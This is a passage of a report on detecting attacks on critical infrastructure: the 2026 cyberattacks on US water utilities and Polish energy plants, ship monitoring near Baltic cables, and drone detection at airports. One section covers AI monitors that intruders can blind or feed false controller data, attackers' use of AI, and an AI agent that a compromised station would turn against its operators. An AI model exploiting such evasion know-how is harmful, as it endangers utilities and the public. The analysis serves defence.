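**Plymouth**, a city of about 80,000 people, noticed sooner and took longer to recover. At about 12:30 a.m. on the same Monday, 14 lift stations, which pump wastewater toward treatment, went offline, and two water towers stopped sending pressure readings. Crews quickly realised that something unusual was happening, according to CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026), and the city disconnected its systems from the outside world and ran everything by hand. Staff drove to the stations and towers to check that they were working.

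The outage ended on Tuesday afternoon, about a day and a half after it began, according to the City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026). It did not affect water levels or quality. The public works director said that if the stations had stopped pumping, sewage could have backed up into basements. A week later the city was still checking sites by hand.

Plymouth's outage lasted roughly twenty times as long as Braham's, yet its residents did not have to change anything. The length of an outage is a poor guide to its harm unless one also knows how well people can manage without the link.

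South St. Paul ran its drinking water system manually, and Maple Plain declared a local emergency to speed up its response. The worst reported effect on customers was in Clayton County, near Atlanta, where a pumping station failed overnight and the pressure dropped. Straight Arrow's *12 states, 100 towns* reports that the utility told nearly 300,000 customers to boil their water. It restored service within hours, according to Jones (2026) in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*. A utility in New Jersey switched to manual operation and lost no service.

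### How firm is the attribution?

The evidence points to Iran, with which the United States had been at war since February 2026, but the agencies had not formally attributed the campaign to anyone by mid-August. In late July officials said that Iran was "likely" responsible. By 10 August American intelligence agencies were confident that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps was behind the campaign, though some debate remained about which of its units had carried it out. One person familiar with the matter told the Inquirer that officials might also be reluctant to contradict President Trump, who had said he didn't think Iran was responsible. All of these accounts came from people who spoke anonymously.

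Officials have said less about who was responsible. In April, EPA (2026) and other agencies had formally attributed an earlier campaign against industrial controllers to groups affiliated with Iran. TechInformed pointed out that the July alert did not identify an attacker or connect the two campaigns. Investigators had also considered whether somebody was pretending to be Iranian. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that Minnesota had not established whether one attacker was responsible for all its incidents.

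Accounts also differ on whether anyone claimed the attacks. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* reports a claim by CyberAv3ngers, a group that experts link to the Revolutionary Guard. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, wrote on 12 August that the group had not taken credit. A claim would be weak evidence of responsibility, since Iranian groups are known to exaggerate.

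According to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*, the Homeland Security secretary told Congress in written testimony that Iranian government hackers and pro-Iranian criminals had targeted American networks since the war began, with growing attention to water and other sectors. That is consistent with Iran being responsible for the July incidents but doesn't establish it. In Poland, CERT Polska concluded from technical evidence that a single attacker carried out all the attacks it first described, and it traced the attack on the smaller heat plant back through one of the same wind farms.

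### Why customers noticed in one country and not the other

The attacker in Poland did more lasting damage to equipment, but the attacks on American utilities affected supply more. According to the FBI and EPA, the effect on each utility depended on the device and its job, whether the controller only monitored equipment or also ran it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. The same factors explain most of the results in Poland.

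| Place | What stopped | What filled the gap | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish wind and solar farms | Reporting and remote commands | Turbines and panels ran without the controllers | None |
| Smaller Polish heat plant | Turbine and water treatment | Staff reloaded backups | None |
| Plymouth | Reporting from lift stations and towers | Crews visited the sites | None |
| Braham | Well and treatment plant | Tower water, then a backup and manual operation | Request to save water |
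| Clayton County | Pumping station | Nothing quickly enough | Boil-water notice |

The first and third rows are mostly loss of view, and the others are loss of control. When equipment stops, customers notice nothing as long as the reserve outlasts the time staff need to find the problem and take over. For a town, the reserve is the water in its tower. A national grid has other power stations, and 30 farms were too small a part of it to matter. Braham had at least a day of water in reserve, and its staff needed two hours to find the problem and take over. In Clayton County, the pressure dropped before anyone could make up for the failed station.

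The outcomes in the two countries differed in good part because the intruders reached different devices. If the Polish attacker had shut down a larger share of the country's generation, the grid might not have had a comparable reserve.

### What would have helped

Most of the American controllers needed only better protection from the internet. Many were wired directly to a mobile modem with no firewall in between. CISA (2026) warned that a utility may not know it has such a modem, because a supplier can install one without documenting it. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which supplies about 135,000 people, has never connected its water system to the internet and was largely unaffected by the attacks. But nobody can check a site from home, so this isolation requires more staff or more driving.

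The FBI and EPA's alert lists a private mobile network among the options, but an intruder had used one to reach a heat plant, according to an account CERT Polska published nine days after the alert. The advice can still be right if the network's operator stops devices on it from contacting each other and the plant treats the network as no safer than the internet. CERT Polska's surveys found that private mobile networks in Poland commonly let devices contact each other, and the team believes the same is true abroad.

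Rules might also help, but the July attacks are weak evidence that they do. Indiana, Maryland and New York require water systems to assess their cyber-security risks, and authorities know of no attacks from this campaign there. But attackers picking 12 of the 50 states at random would miss all three about 43% of the time.

In 2023 the EPA tried to require such assessments nationally. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, a federal court halted the rule, and the agency withdrew it. An Arkansas utility was among the victims in July 2026. Gus Serino, a control systems consultant, told the Inquirer that fixing the weaknesses these assessments find is fairly cheap and would remove most of the easy targets. The largest association of water utilities, which had joined the case against the rule, now wants minimum requirements, but overseen by a body other than the EPA.

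The Polish substations had main and backup communication links, but both depended on the same controller, so damaging it cut off contact with the site. To keep monitoring at least the pressure or voltage, an operator would need a second sensor with its own transmitter.

Tested backups worked well at Braham and at the smaller Polish plant. At least one American utility found unauthorised changes to controller programs at several sites, so staff should check that a backup is clean before they restore it. Copying logs to a central store keeps a hurried reset from destroying the evidence of how the intruder got in.

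The manual fallback saved Plymouth, and the FBI and EPA, like other official bodies, tell utilities to practise it, but it is limited by the number of staff. Plymouth had 16 silent sites. If a crew needs 20 minutes to drive to each one and check it, a full round takes more than five hours, whereas an automated system may take a reading every minute. Extra staff can cover a day and a half this way, but weeks would be much harder, and an attack on dozens of towns at once would make it difficult to borrow crews from neighbours. A utility that cuts its field staff because it trusts remote monitoring also weakens its fallback, much as the Israeli army did when it relied on the barrier and posted fewer soldiers.

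### What this means for AI monitors

An AI monitor in a Polish control room would have received nothing from the 30 farms, however accurate it was on ordinary data. Running the model on the site's own controller, as some newer equipment allows, would not have helped, because the intruders disabled or locked the controllers. The monitor would need to run on a separate device and have a separate way to raise the alarm.

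Many sites losing contact at once is a warning sign, as it was with the cameras at the Gaza barrier, but an anomaly detector that scores only the readings it receives will miss it. The main innocent explanation for Plymouth's 14 stations losing contact was a failure of the mobile network they share. A monitoring system could check whether other customers on that network are still connected and alert a person if they are.

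Learned detectors might have been most useful at the smaller heat plant. Controllers in a plant tend to exchange the same few messages with the same few devices, so an intruder who contacts every address in turn should stand out. The intruder did this on 21 December, eight days before the attack. CERT Polska recommends monitoring traffic between the private network and the plant for departures from its expected pattern, which anomaly detectors are designed to do. But the alarm would have helped only if someone had taken it seriously, and it would have gone off on the Sunday before Christmas, at a plant where staff later took a stopped turbine for a contractor's mistake.

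An intruder who can rewrite a controller's program may also be able to make it report normal values. The altered programs in the United States show that this is a realistic concern. An AI monitor that depends on such a controller would be judging data chosen by the intruder. The best check is a source of information that doesn't pass through the controller, such as an independent gauge or an operator who can see that the water tower isn't filling.

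Attackers use AI too. In August 2026, CISA said hackers were using it to help them attack one manufacturer's industrial equipment, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US water sector hack raises concerns over Iran-linked cyberattacks*. An intruder also used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. AI may make such attacks easier and more frequent.

McLaughlin reports that Vanderbilt University is working on a project, with money from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, to train AI agents that defend water controls in real time. An agent running in Plymouth's control room would have lost contact with the lift stations along with everybody else. An agent running at each station could have kept monitoring without the link, but an intruder who took it over would gain whatever control it had over the pumps. Staff would still need to be able to switch it off and run the station by hand.

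## Watching ships near undersea cables

Owners of seabed cables have a harder job than the Polish and American operators, who at least owned the devices that stopped reporting to them. The threat to a cable comes from other people's ships, and most information about a ship's movements comes from the ship itself.

Anchors and fishing nets are the usual threats to undersea cables. About 150 to 200 cable faults occur worldwide each year, most of them accidental (Jacobs, *The cables powering the internet are under the ocean*). *The United Kingdom's Subsea Infrastructure* (Malcolm and Chapsos, 2026) attributes most damage to natural hazards, fishing and anchoring, and considers shallow coastal waters more vulnerable because they are often busier. But several breaks in the Baltic Sea since 2022 have led European governments to suspect sabotage and to look for ways to spot a dangerous ship before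 it reaches a cable.

### What a ship reports about itself

Large ships carry a transponder for the *Automatic Identification System* (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's identity number, position, course and speed by radio. AIS was originally designed to help ships avoid each other, but shore stations and satellites can also pick up the broadcasts, so anyone with access to them can monitor traffic over a cable cheaply.

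AIS is vulnerable to evasion because it relies on the crew's cooperation. Crews can switch the transponder off or spoof it to give a false identity or position. Rodríguez, Irigoien and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of suspicious behaviour through anomalies in the tracking data*, treated errors in fishing boats' records as possible evidence of manipulation and suggested that gaps in transmission could help reveal illegal activity. But gaps can also have innocent causes, including technical faults, radio interference and weak signals (*Monitoring of Underwater Critical Infrastructures*, 2023).

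Even ships that aren't trying to evade monitoring leave gaps in their position reports. *Vessel Detection and Localization Using Distributed Acoustic Sensing* (Ramirez-Torres, Macias-Guarasa and colleagues, 2025) collected the records of 745 ships off the Belgian coast. International recommendations call for most moving ships to report at least every 30 seconds, but 88% appeared only every one to three minutes. At the average speed of 10.2 knots, a ship covers about 315 metres in a minute.

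Tian, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *DAS-AIS Association Patterns for Vessel Monitoring on an Operational Subsea Fibre Link*, studied a working telecoms cable between Dublin and North Wales for a week, in which ships crossed it 460 times. The typical gap in AIS reports around a crossing was about a minute. In roughly 5% of crossings the gap was longer than 25 minutes, enough for a ship at 10 knots to travel almost eight kilometres, and the longest gaps lasted about 1.7 hours. Software that raised an alarm for every gap longer than 25 minutes would produce about three alarms a day on this cable alone.

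### How software scores a ship

Monitoring software flags ships that behave differently from others in the same place. Much of the research that *Monitoring of Underwater Critical Infrastructures* reviews uses old AIS records to work out ships' normal routes and flag ships that leave them. Other methods predict a ship's movements and test whether its reported positions differ from the prediction by more than chance would explain. Fewer researchers have studied the simpler signal of a ship entering a marked zone.

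Suppose, with invented numbers, that ships on one route average 10 knots with a standard deviation of 1.5 knots, and one of them slows to 6. That is 2.7 standard deviations below the average, and if speeds follow a bell curve, only about 0.4% of ships would be that slow. The software could add to the score if the ship also turns away from the route, and again if it is close to a cable. Distance also shows how urgent the alarm is, since a ship five kilometres from the cable at 6 knots will reach it in about 27 minutes.

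A high score means that the ship is behaving unusually, but the cause may be innocent, such as engine trouble, bad weather or a wait for a place in port. Ships cross the Irish cable about 24,000 times a year at the rate Tian and colleagues recorded. A rule that wrongly flagged 1% of those crossings would produce about 240 false alarms a year on that cable alone, and hardly any real ones, because real threats are rare.

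### Sensors that do not need the crew's help

Catching a ship that sends no AIS signal, or a false one, requires observing it by other means and comparing those observations with the AIS data. A ship that a satellite can see but that sends no AIS signal is suspicious, and so is an AIS signal from a place where radar shows no ship.

| Source | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite radar | Finds ships over wide areas, in any weather | Slow to process; waves cause false alarms |
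| Satellite cameras | Pictures of ships | Much less accurate at night and in severe weather |
| Coastal radar | Follows ships near the shore | Limited range |
| Fibre in the cable | Detects nearby ships at all hours | Sensitivity varies along the cable |

The last of these, *distributed acoustic sensing*, uses the optical fibre as a row of microphones. A device on shore sends laser pulses down the fibre, and the glass scatters a little of the light back. The time the light takes to return shows how far along the fibre it was scattered. Sound from a ship's engine or propeller slightly stretches the fibre, which changes the returning light. Ramirez-Torres and colleagues got 2,774 sensing points from 28 kilometres of fibre off the Belgian coast.

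They trained machine-learning models on ten days of recordings from that cable to detect ships within a kilometre and estimate their distance. The models' F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are right, was above 90%, and their distance estimates were off by 141 metres on average. These are good results, but the researchers tested a single cable and do not say that the trained models would work on another. The cable was also a favourable one, lying 4.7 metres under the seabed on average, which helps vibrations reach the fibre.

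Background noise on the Irish cable was about 11 decibels higher in one section than in another, or more than ten times the power, so a ship that stands out in the quiet section might be hard to detect in the noisy one. At a few points the noise rose and fell with the tide. In one case the strongest vibration was 709 metres from the position the ship's reports implied, and in other cases several ships were so close together that nobody could tell which had made the noise. Tian and colleagues also found a short, strong signal that did not look like a ship but would have triggered a false alarm in a detector that measured only loudness.

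Neither study measured how often the fibre detects a ship with its transponder off. Ramirez-Torres and colleagues used AIS to decide when a ship was there, so their test could have counted a correct detection of such a ship as a false alarm. Tian and colleagues found vibrations that looked like a passing ship but matched no AIS report, and they had no third source to confirm them. A direct test would be to send a ship over the cable at known times with its transponder off. This could be the start of a red-team exercise, since nobody in either study was trying to avoid detection.

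### Systems in use and on trial

Britain's defence ministry announced Nordic Warden in January 2025, within two weeks of the damage to EstLink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia. The system serves the Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of ten northern European countries. It uses AI to combine AIS with other data and calculate the risk from each ship that enters one of 22 areas of interest, and it warns the member countries and NATO when the risk is high. Its operators had also added to the system ships they believed were part of Russia's "shadow fleet", which carries Russian oil while avoiding Western sanctions. The announcement gave no detection rate or false alarm rate.

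VIGIMARE, an EU project led from Laurea University of Applied Sciences in Finland, began in 2024 and should run until the end of 2027. It grew out of a project that used AI to spot icebergs, oil slicks and ships in distress in Arctic waters. After explosions damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022, the researchers realised that the same software could help protect the seabed. An article from the EU's research magazine, reprinted in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, describes a design in which a ship that suddenly slows near a cable sets off an alarm, and satellite images reveal ships that aren't transmitting a signal. The team also hopes to add coastal radar and fibre sensing on a cable belonging to Cinia, a Finnish state-owned company. It planned trials in the Baltic, Mediterranean and Irish seas.

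Johanna Karvonen, who coordinates VIGIMARE, says that the Baltic incidents are ironically useful because they provide data for training the software. This makes them less useful for testing it. If the software has learned from a particular incident, its success in recognising that incident is weak evidence that it would recognise the next one. There have also been few such incidents, and the ships in them were easy to find once someone looked, whereas a careful saboteur might behave differently.

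Finland introduced its own fibre sensing system in 2026. *Finland deploys new system to detect threats to undersea cables* (Morales, 2026) reports that it measures vibrations from the seabed and alerts the authorities and cable operators to suspicious activity. Alerting both makes sense because a cable company has no power to stop a ship, and a coastguard may not know that a cable has failed.

New Zealand began a 24-hour warning service in June 2026. When a ship's behaviour puts a cable at risk, software alerts staff, who contact the crew directly to explain the danger and their legal duties in a protected zone. According to the New Zealand Government's *Protecting our critical underwater infrastructure* (2026), the service followed a successful trial in two cable areas, and the companies that own the cables pay for the surveillance. The minister called the trial "a winner" but gave no figures,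 so it is unclear how many alerts were false or how many ships changed course.

When an alert is false, the New Zealand service's staff have wasted only a radio call, so they can tolerate far more false alarms than a navy that has to send a ship. The service should also work well against the most common cause of damage, a crew that does not realise it is near a cable, but it would do much less against a crew that intends to cut one.

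### Christmas Day 2024 in the Gulf of Finland

On 25 December 2024 the tanker Eagle S, sailing under the flag of the Cook Islands, was on its way from the Russian port of Ust-Luga to the Mediterranean. Its port-side anchor fell to the seabed, and the ship dragged it for about 90 kilometres. These times come from the prosecution's charges, as set out in Helsinki District Court's *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025):

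| Finnish time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:26 | The anchor damages EstLink 2 |
| 15:20 | The authorities call the ship; its officers say both anchors are up and secured |
| 18:04 | The anchor damages a telecoms cable |
| 18:31 to 18:44 | It damages three more |
| About 18:50 | On the authorities' orders, the crew raises the chain, and the anchor breaks off |

The ship was not hard to find. Janes reports that observers had seen it slow down and linger over EstLink 2, and nothing in the charges suggests that it hid its position. The prosecution says that the dragging anchor markedly reduced the ship's speed and engine revolutions, and that the officers failed to investigate. The officers said that the chief engineer had blamed a mechanical problem, that the weather was bad, and that nobody could see the anchor fall from the bridge. One officer said he had answered the 15:20 call in good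 faith, because the crew had not lowered the anchor since leaving port.

EstLink 2 could carry 650 megawatts, and a lawyer for Fingrid, Finland's grid company, compared losing it to losing a nuclear power station. The Finnish grid still worked normally, and other cables took over most of the interrupted telecoms traffic.

### Could an earlier alert have prevented the damage?

Karvonen told the EU's magazine that the ship had dragged its anchor for a long time before anybody noticed, and that an AI warning might have prevented or at least limited the damage. What a warning could have done differs between the power cable and the four telecoms cables.

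The warning time for EstLink 2 depends on when the anchor fell, which the judgment does not give, but the length of the drag allows a rough estimate. The crew raised the chain about 6.4 hours after the anchor hit the cable. If the ship averaged 7.6 knots, it would have covered all 90 kilometres in that time, so the anchor would have fallen just before it reached the cable. If the ship averaged 6 knots, the anchor would have been on the seabed for about 1.7 hours before it hit. The available warning was therefore somewhere between almost nothing and perhaps a couple of hours. In that time, someone would have had to notice the drop in speed, decide that it mattered and persuade the crew to inspect the anchor.

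Persuading the crew could have been the hardest part. When the authorities called, they already knew that a cable had failed, and the officers still told them that the anchors were secure. An earlier call about only a drop in speed would probably have received the same answer. The authorities needed evidence strong enough to overrule the crew. Mikko Tiensuu, an adviser at Cinia, says that fibre sensing could detect whether a ship is dragging an anchor. If this works reliably, the authorities could have told the crew to check the anchor instead of asking where it was.

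The telecoms cables had a much better chance of being saved. Almost three hours passed between the damage to EstLink 2 and the call to the ship, and nearly as long again before the next cable failed. Software could have shortened the first delay by matching the time and place of the power failure with ships that had just crossed the cable. This is far easier than predicting sabotage, because the fault is already known and only a few ships can have caused it. Tiensuu similarly says that early warning can't always prevent damage but could stop a ship from breaking several cables one after another.

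However, the damage to those four cables, which an alert could most easily have prevented, made up only about 1% of the claimed losses. Fingrid and its Estonian partner claimed about €55 million for repairs to EstLink 2 and €50 million in lost earnings, while prosecutors put the telecoms companies' losses at €1 million or more. The damage to the four cables would still have been worth preventing, since losing several cables at once is more dangerous than losing one, and prosecutors thought the ship would very likely have damaged more if the authorities had not stopped it.

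### Reaching the ship in time

Fibre sensing that detects a ship one kilometre away gives only about three minutes' warning if the ship is travelling at 10.2 knots. Ramirez-Torres and colleagues point out that an earlier method, which Huang and colleagues tested on a much larger set of ship recordings, recognised ships by their wakes and so could not identify a ship before it crossed the cable. Fibre on one cable can still help to protect the next cable on the ship's route, but Eagle S damaged the last three cables it hit in 13 minutes, too quickly for a patrol boat to intervene unless it was already nearby.

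NATO has therefore sent ships, aircraft and drones to patrol the Baltic in an operation called Baltic Sentry. According to Jacobs, a spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that the operation had improved deterrence. That may be true, but deterrence is hard to measure because nobody knows how many ships would otherwise have cut a cable.

On 31 December 2025, almost a year after Nordic Warden was announced, the cargo ship Fitburg damaged two undersea cables. Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) reports that the ship dragged its anchor chain and part of its anchor for about 130 kilometres over several hours, passing over nine cables and a gas pipeline. The authorities first noticed a fault in a cable between Helsinki and Tallinn, and found that the anchor was down only when they stopped the ship, according to 24 Chasa's *Руски капитан получи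 3,5 години затвор за саботаж на подводни кабели*. In the EstLink 2 case a year earlier, a damaged cable had also led the authorities to a ship.

Boarding a ship is expensive. The operation against Eagle S and the investigation cost the Finnish police about €1.39 million extra, mostly for overtime at Christmas, according to LB.ua's *операція проти судна Eagle S обійшлася Фінляндії майже в 14 млн євро* (2026), whose headline misplaces the decimal point. That is far less than a repair bill of €55 million, but no country could board every ship that slows down near a cable. Speed of repair matters too. Marine Technology News' *Evolving Strategies for Subsea Cable Security* (2026) reports an industry association's view that response is a greater challenge than monitoring, because repairs depend on scarce ships and crews.

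### Accident or sabotage?

Other Baltic cases show how hard it is to tell deliberate damage from an accident. In January 2025 Swedish authorities seized the bulk carrier Vezhen over a damaged cable. Riviera's *Finland to release tanker suspected of undersea cable damage* reports that prosecutors cleared the crew after finding that two anchor locks were not working and that a wave had hit the third. The ship had then dragged its anchor for 24 hours. Swedish investigators could not determine whether the crew of the Yi Peng 3 had damaged two cables on purpose in November 2024. Lloyd's List reported that one expert thought it "highly implausible" that the crew had failed to notice a lowered anchor for a day and a half. In 2025, however, a court in Taiwan sentenced a captain to three years in prison for deliberate cable cutting.

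An alarm doesn't need to distinguish an accident from sabotage, because a dragged anchor can break the cable either way and the first response is to get the crew to stop and check the anchor. The distinction matters later, when a government has to decide whether it can punish anyone. A saboteur who drags an anchor with the transponder on can claim it was an accident, and monitoring data alone may not disprove that.

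### The court cases

Nobody has been convicted over the damage to EstLink 2. Prosecutors accused the three officers of Eagle S of intentionally neglecting their duties, but not of meaning to cut the cables. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the officers had neglected their duties. It ruled that the dragging anchor was an "incident of navigation", and the damage happened outside Finland's territorial waters. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only a ship's flag state or the crew's home countries may prosecute the crew over such an incident there.

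The Helsinki Court of Appeal overturned this decision on 27 August 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Has the Eagle Landed?*, 2026). According to a law firm's summary quoted in Dagens PS's *Rättegång efter kabelsabotage*, the court accepted that the anchor had fallen by accident, but held that the event stopped being an accident when the crew gave the authorities wrong information and let the anchor drag for more than three further hours. The radio call therefore mattered legally even though it failed to stop the ship. On this reasoning, an earlier alert and call would make it harder for a crew to plead accident if they carried on.

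The appeal court sent the case back to the District Court for trial, but the three men had already left Finland (Martin, 2026, *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*). They and the shipping company have asked Finland's Supreme Court for permission to appeal, and LB.ua reported in late October that the decision was still pending. Dagens PS calls the question of jurisdiction settled, but it describes the August ruling.

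The Fitburg case went further, and on 5 November 2026 the District Court convicted the captain and the boatswain of aggravated sabotage. It had heard evidence that the anchor's locking mechanism worked and that the anchor was up when the ship left St Petersburg the day before. The captain received three years and six months in prison and the boatswain two years and ten months. Both can appeal.

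## Detecting drones over airports and energy sites

A drone over an airport may leave no trace, unlike the ships Eagle S and Fitburg, which left broken cables as evidence. The airport still has to decide within minutes whether to stop flights. Copenhagen and Munich airports both stopped flights in autumn 2025 because people thought they had seen drones. Official inquiries and answers since then have not proved that a drone was at either airport. No published finding attributes the closures to an AI detector.

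### Copenhagen and Munich

Copenhagen Airport suspended flights on the evening of 22 September. The next day police described two or three large drones and a skilled pilot who seemed to be showing off, according to the Associated Press's *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours* (2025). The prime minister called it the most serious attack on Denmark's critical infrastructure (Burke and Silk, *Denmark PM*, 2025). *Drohnenvorfälle an Flughäfen*, published by airsight, a company that sells services to airports, gives about four hours of closure, 109 cancelled flights, 51 diversions and more than 20,000 affected passengers.

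Nine months later the police closed the case without a suspect. Jeppesen and Rasmussen (2026) report in *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* that police could neither confirm nor rule out drones. *The Drone That Wasn’t* (2026), published by the drone trade outlet sUAS News, describes an airport worker who reported large objects with bright lights and told investigators she had never seen a real drone. Police told witnesses they had seen aircraft and camera artefacts, and a helicopter searching for the drones was itself reported as a new sighting. The sUAS News headline implies there was no drone, which goes further than the police finding.

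Journalists who checked at the time did no better. EBU Spotlight's *Drone sightings close Copenhagen and Oslo airports*, a fact check by European broadcasters, worked out where videos had been filmed, consulted an expert and official statements, and rated the videos as showing drones near the airport. But knowing where a video was filmed doesn't establish what a light in the sky was, and the official statements were probably based on similar sightings.

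Munich Airport closed on the evenings of 2 and 3 October. The first closure led to 17 cancellations and 15 diversions, and the second to 23 diversions and 58 cancelled or postponed flights, Passenger Terminal Today reported. After more drone sightings early on 4 October, airlines cancelled about 170 of the 1,000 or more take-offs and landings that day, according to Munich Airport (2025).

When a member of the Bavarian state parliament asked how many drones had provably been at Munich Airport, the interior ministry replied that it could give no number, because several people might have reported the same drone and some might have mistaken other aircraft for one (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 29.10.2025*, 2025). In another answer published by the Landtag, the ministry said the police had used a detection device but could not intervene, and it withheld the details.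 When the airport closed again on 18 October, police found nothing, according to Associated Press' *Germany’s Munich Airport temporarily closed following drone reports, but nothing found* (2025).

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) estimated the cost of reported drone incidents at airports in 2025. Its study, summarised in Silicon Saxony's *DLR* (2026), began with 226 reports and found 116 relevant incidents at 25 airports. These cost airlines and airports at least €60 million (at least €500,000 per incident), or up to €160 million if delays that spread to later flights are included. According to *Drones at German airports*, DLR had put the total cost of nine full closures in 2024 at about €500,000. Those closures lasted 32 minutes on average. Neither estimate depends on whether a drone was really there. The two cover different costs, but DLR also says that costs rise in jumps once an airport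 has used up the slack in its schedule.

### How many sightings were real?

The Dutch newspaper Trouw checked about 60 reports from 11 European countries between August and November 2025. The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025) gives the results:

| Finding | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed Russian drones | 4 |
| Hobby or tourist drones | 3 |
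| Aircraft, ships, stars and other objects | 11 |
| Impossible to verify | 40 |

Seven of the 18 reports with an explanation (39%) involved a drone. The true share among all 58 could be from 12%, if none of the unverified reports involved a drone, to 81%, if all of them did. Trouw confirmed the Russian drones from debris or because NATO aircraft had shot them down, and a drone that flew home would have left no such evidence. The study is therefore good evidence that many alarms were false, but weak evidence of how many drones got away.

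The Danish Defence Command's *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026) counts almost 200 reports of possible drones from the armed forces in the two weeks after the Copenhagen closure. Some of the sightings were very probably not drones, but the command concluded from soldiers' observations and technical data that several were. The number of reports rose as the forces posted more people to watch the sky, so the extra watching may explain some of the increase.

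The command also did not know clearly how many drones normally flew over its bases, which made it hard to judge whether the situation was unusual. Ordinary drone traffic can be heavy. In a pilot project in The Hague, the city and police detected more than 11,600 drone flights in a year, or about 32 a day, which was more than they had expected, according to the Municipality of The Hague's *More than 11,600 drone flights have been detected in The Hague*.

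### What each sensor picks up

Ordinary airport equipment is little help in detecting small drones. Dutch air traffic controllers can't see them on radar or from the tower, so most reports come from pilots, who find it hard to judge a drone's height and distance, according to LVNL's *DRONE REPORTS BY PILOTS*. Detecting small drones takes specialised sensors, which come in four main kinds.

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo. The delay gives the distance, and a change in frequency gives the speed. A receiver detects the radio signals between a drone and its pilot, and software compares them with the patterns of known drone models. Cameras record visible light or heat, and software trained on pictures searches the images for the shape and movement of a drone. Microphones pick up the hum of the rotors.

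| Sensor | What can cause a false alarm | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Birds | Small drones return a weak echo |
| Radio receiver | Other radio equipment | The drone has to be transmitting |
| Camera | Aircraft, birds, stars | Fog, darkness and distance |
| Microphone | Engines and machinery | Short range, especially in wind |

Like AIS at sea, a radio receiver can only detect a target that transmits. Radar does not need a signal from the drone, but *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025) reports that false positives from birds are still a problem. Jet engines at airports, and turbines and transformers at power stations, can drown out the sound of a drone's rotors. A power station's steel structures may also block or scatter radar. The German government told parliament in April 2026 that no universal system could reliably detect every kind of attack over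 a large area, and that airports would need a network of different systems (Bundestag, *Entwicklung von Systemen zur systematischen Drohnendetektion*, 2026).

### How software combines them

The software first groups readings that belong together. If radar places an object over the north fence while a camera pointed there shows something moving, the software treats both readings as the same object and follows it from reading to reading. It then combines the evidence into a single score.

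One way to combine alarms from several sensors is to multiply odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a thousand of the objects a system follows is a drone. The radar flags 90% of drones and 5% of other objects, so a radar alarm multiplies the odds by 90/5 = 18, and the chance that the object is a drone rises from 0.1% to about 1.8%. If a camera that flags 80% of drones and 2% of other objects also raises an alarm, the odds are multiplied by 40 and the chance rises to 42%. An alarm from a radio receiver that flags 70% of drones and 1% of other objects multiplies the odds by 70, which raises the chance to 98%. Alarms from all three sensors could justify closing an airport, though an alarm from any one of them would not.

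The multiplication works only if the sensors make errors independently, but a gull at dusk might cause errors in both radar and camera. The program must also account for sensors that detect nothing. On a clear day, a camera that detects no drone cuts the odds that one is present to about a fifth of their previous value. In fog, the same result barely changes the odds, so the program needs weather data.

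Newer systems train one neural network on data from several sensors at once instead of using a hand-made rule. The network can learn combinations that nobody thought of, but it can't make up for bad sensors. *A Multimodal Transformer Approach for UAV Detection and Aerial Object Recognition* (2025) cites 2023 field experiments by Lee and colleagues with cameras, radar and microphones, in which combining sensors helped as long as each was at least minimally reliable on its own.

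### What tests have measured

*DroneShield-AI* (2026) tested a radio detector on short stretches of recorded signal, not at a live airfield. The detector missed 13 of the 1,776 stretches that contained a drone (a 99.3% detection rate) and raised 14 false alarms in the 384 that did not (a 3.6% false alarm rate). More than four fifths of the stretches contained a drone, so less than 1% of the alarms were false. If only one stretch in a thousand contained a drone, about 97% of the alarms would be false at the same error rates. The detector also identified the type of drone correctly only about two thirds of the time.

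The same project's sound detector was 98% accurate, but a method using only four simple statistics reached 93% on the same recordings. The recordings without drones came from unrelated collections, so they differed from the drone recordings in ways that had nothing to do with drones. The project also built software to combine radio, sound and pictures, but could not measure its accuracy because the three datasets came from different places and times.

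A field trial can test several sensors at once by flying one drone past all of them. *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection* (2025) describes an experiment at an outdoor research site with radio sensors on four towers and a radar on a ten-metre mast beside one of them. The drone flew a known, repeatable course, so the researchers could compare the sensors' reports with its actual position. This is a sound way to measure misses and position errors, but measuring false alarms requires weeks of observing ordinary sky with birds, aircraft and weather.

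Germany has run such longer tests at Frankfurt Airport, where the federal police have operated a drone defence system since early 2025. Several test campaigns lasted weeks. In its April answer, the government called the partial results unique in scope and quality but gave no detection or false alarm rates. The secrecy is understandable because attackers could exploit known weaknesses, but it leaves smaller airports with little except manufacturers' claims when they choose a system.

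### Four hours at Leipzig

In an attack on 4 August 2026, a drone went unnoticed at Leipzig/Halle Airport for more than four hours. Surveillance cameras recorded it entering the airport at 7:28 p.m., German reporters found (Fakti.bg's *On the verge of disaster*), but staff only spotted it at 11:42 p.m., moving between two Ukrainian cargo planes. It carried explosives and a detonator, according to the federal prosecutor's statement in The Straits Times' *Top prosecutor leads drone probe in suspected attack on Germany’s national security*. The Irish Times' *How luck, not security, prevented disaster at Leipzig airport* (2026) credits a defective detonator and an alert bus driver with preventing disaster. By September the German government held Russia responsible, according to *Federal Government* (2026).

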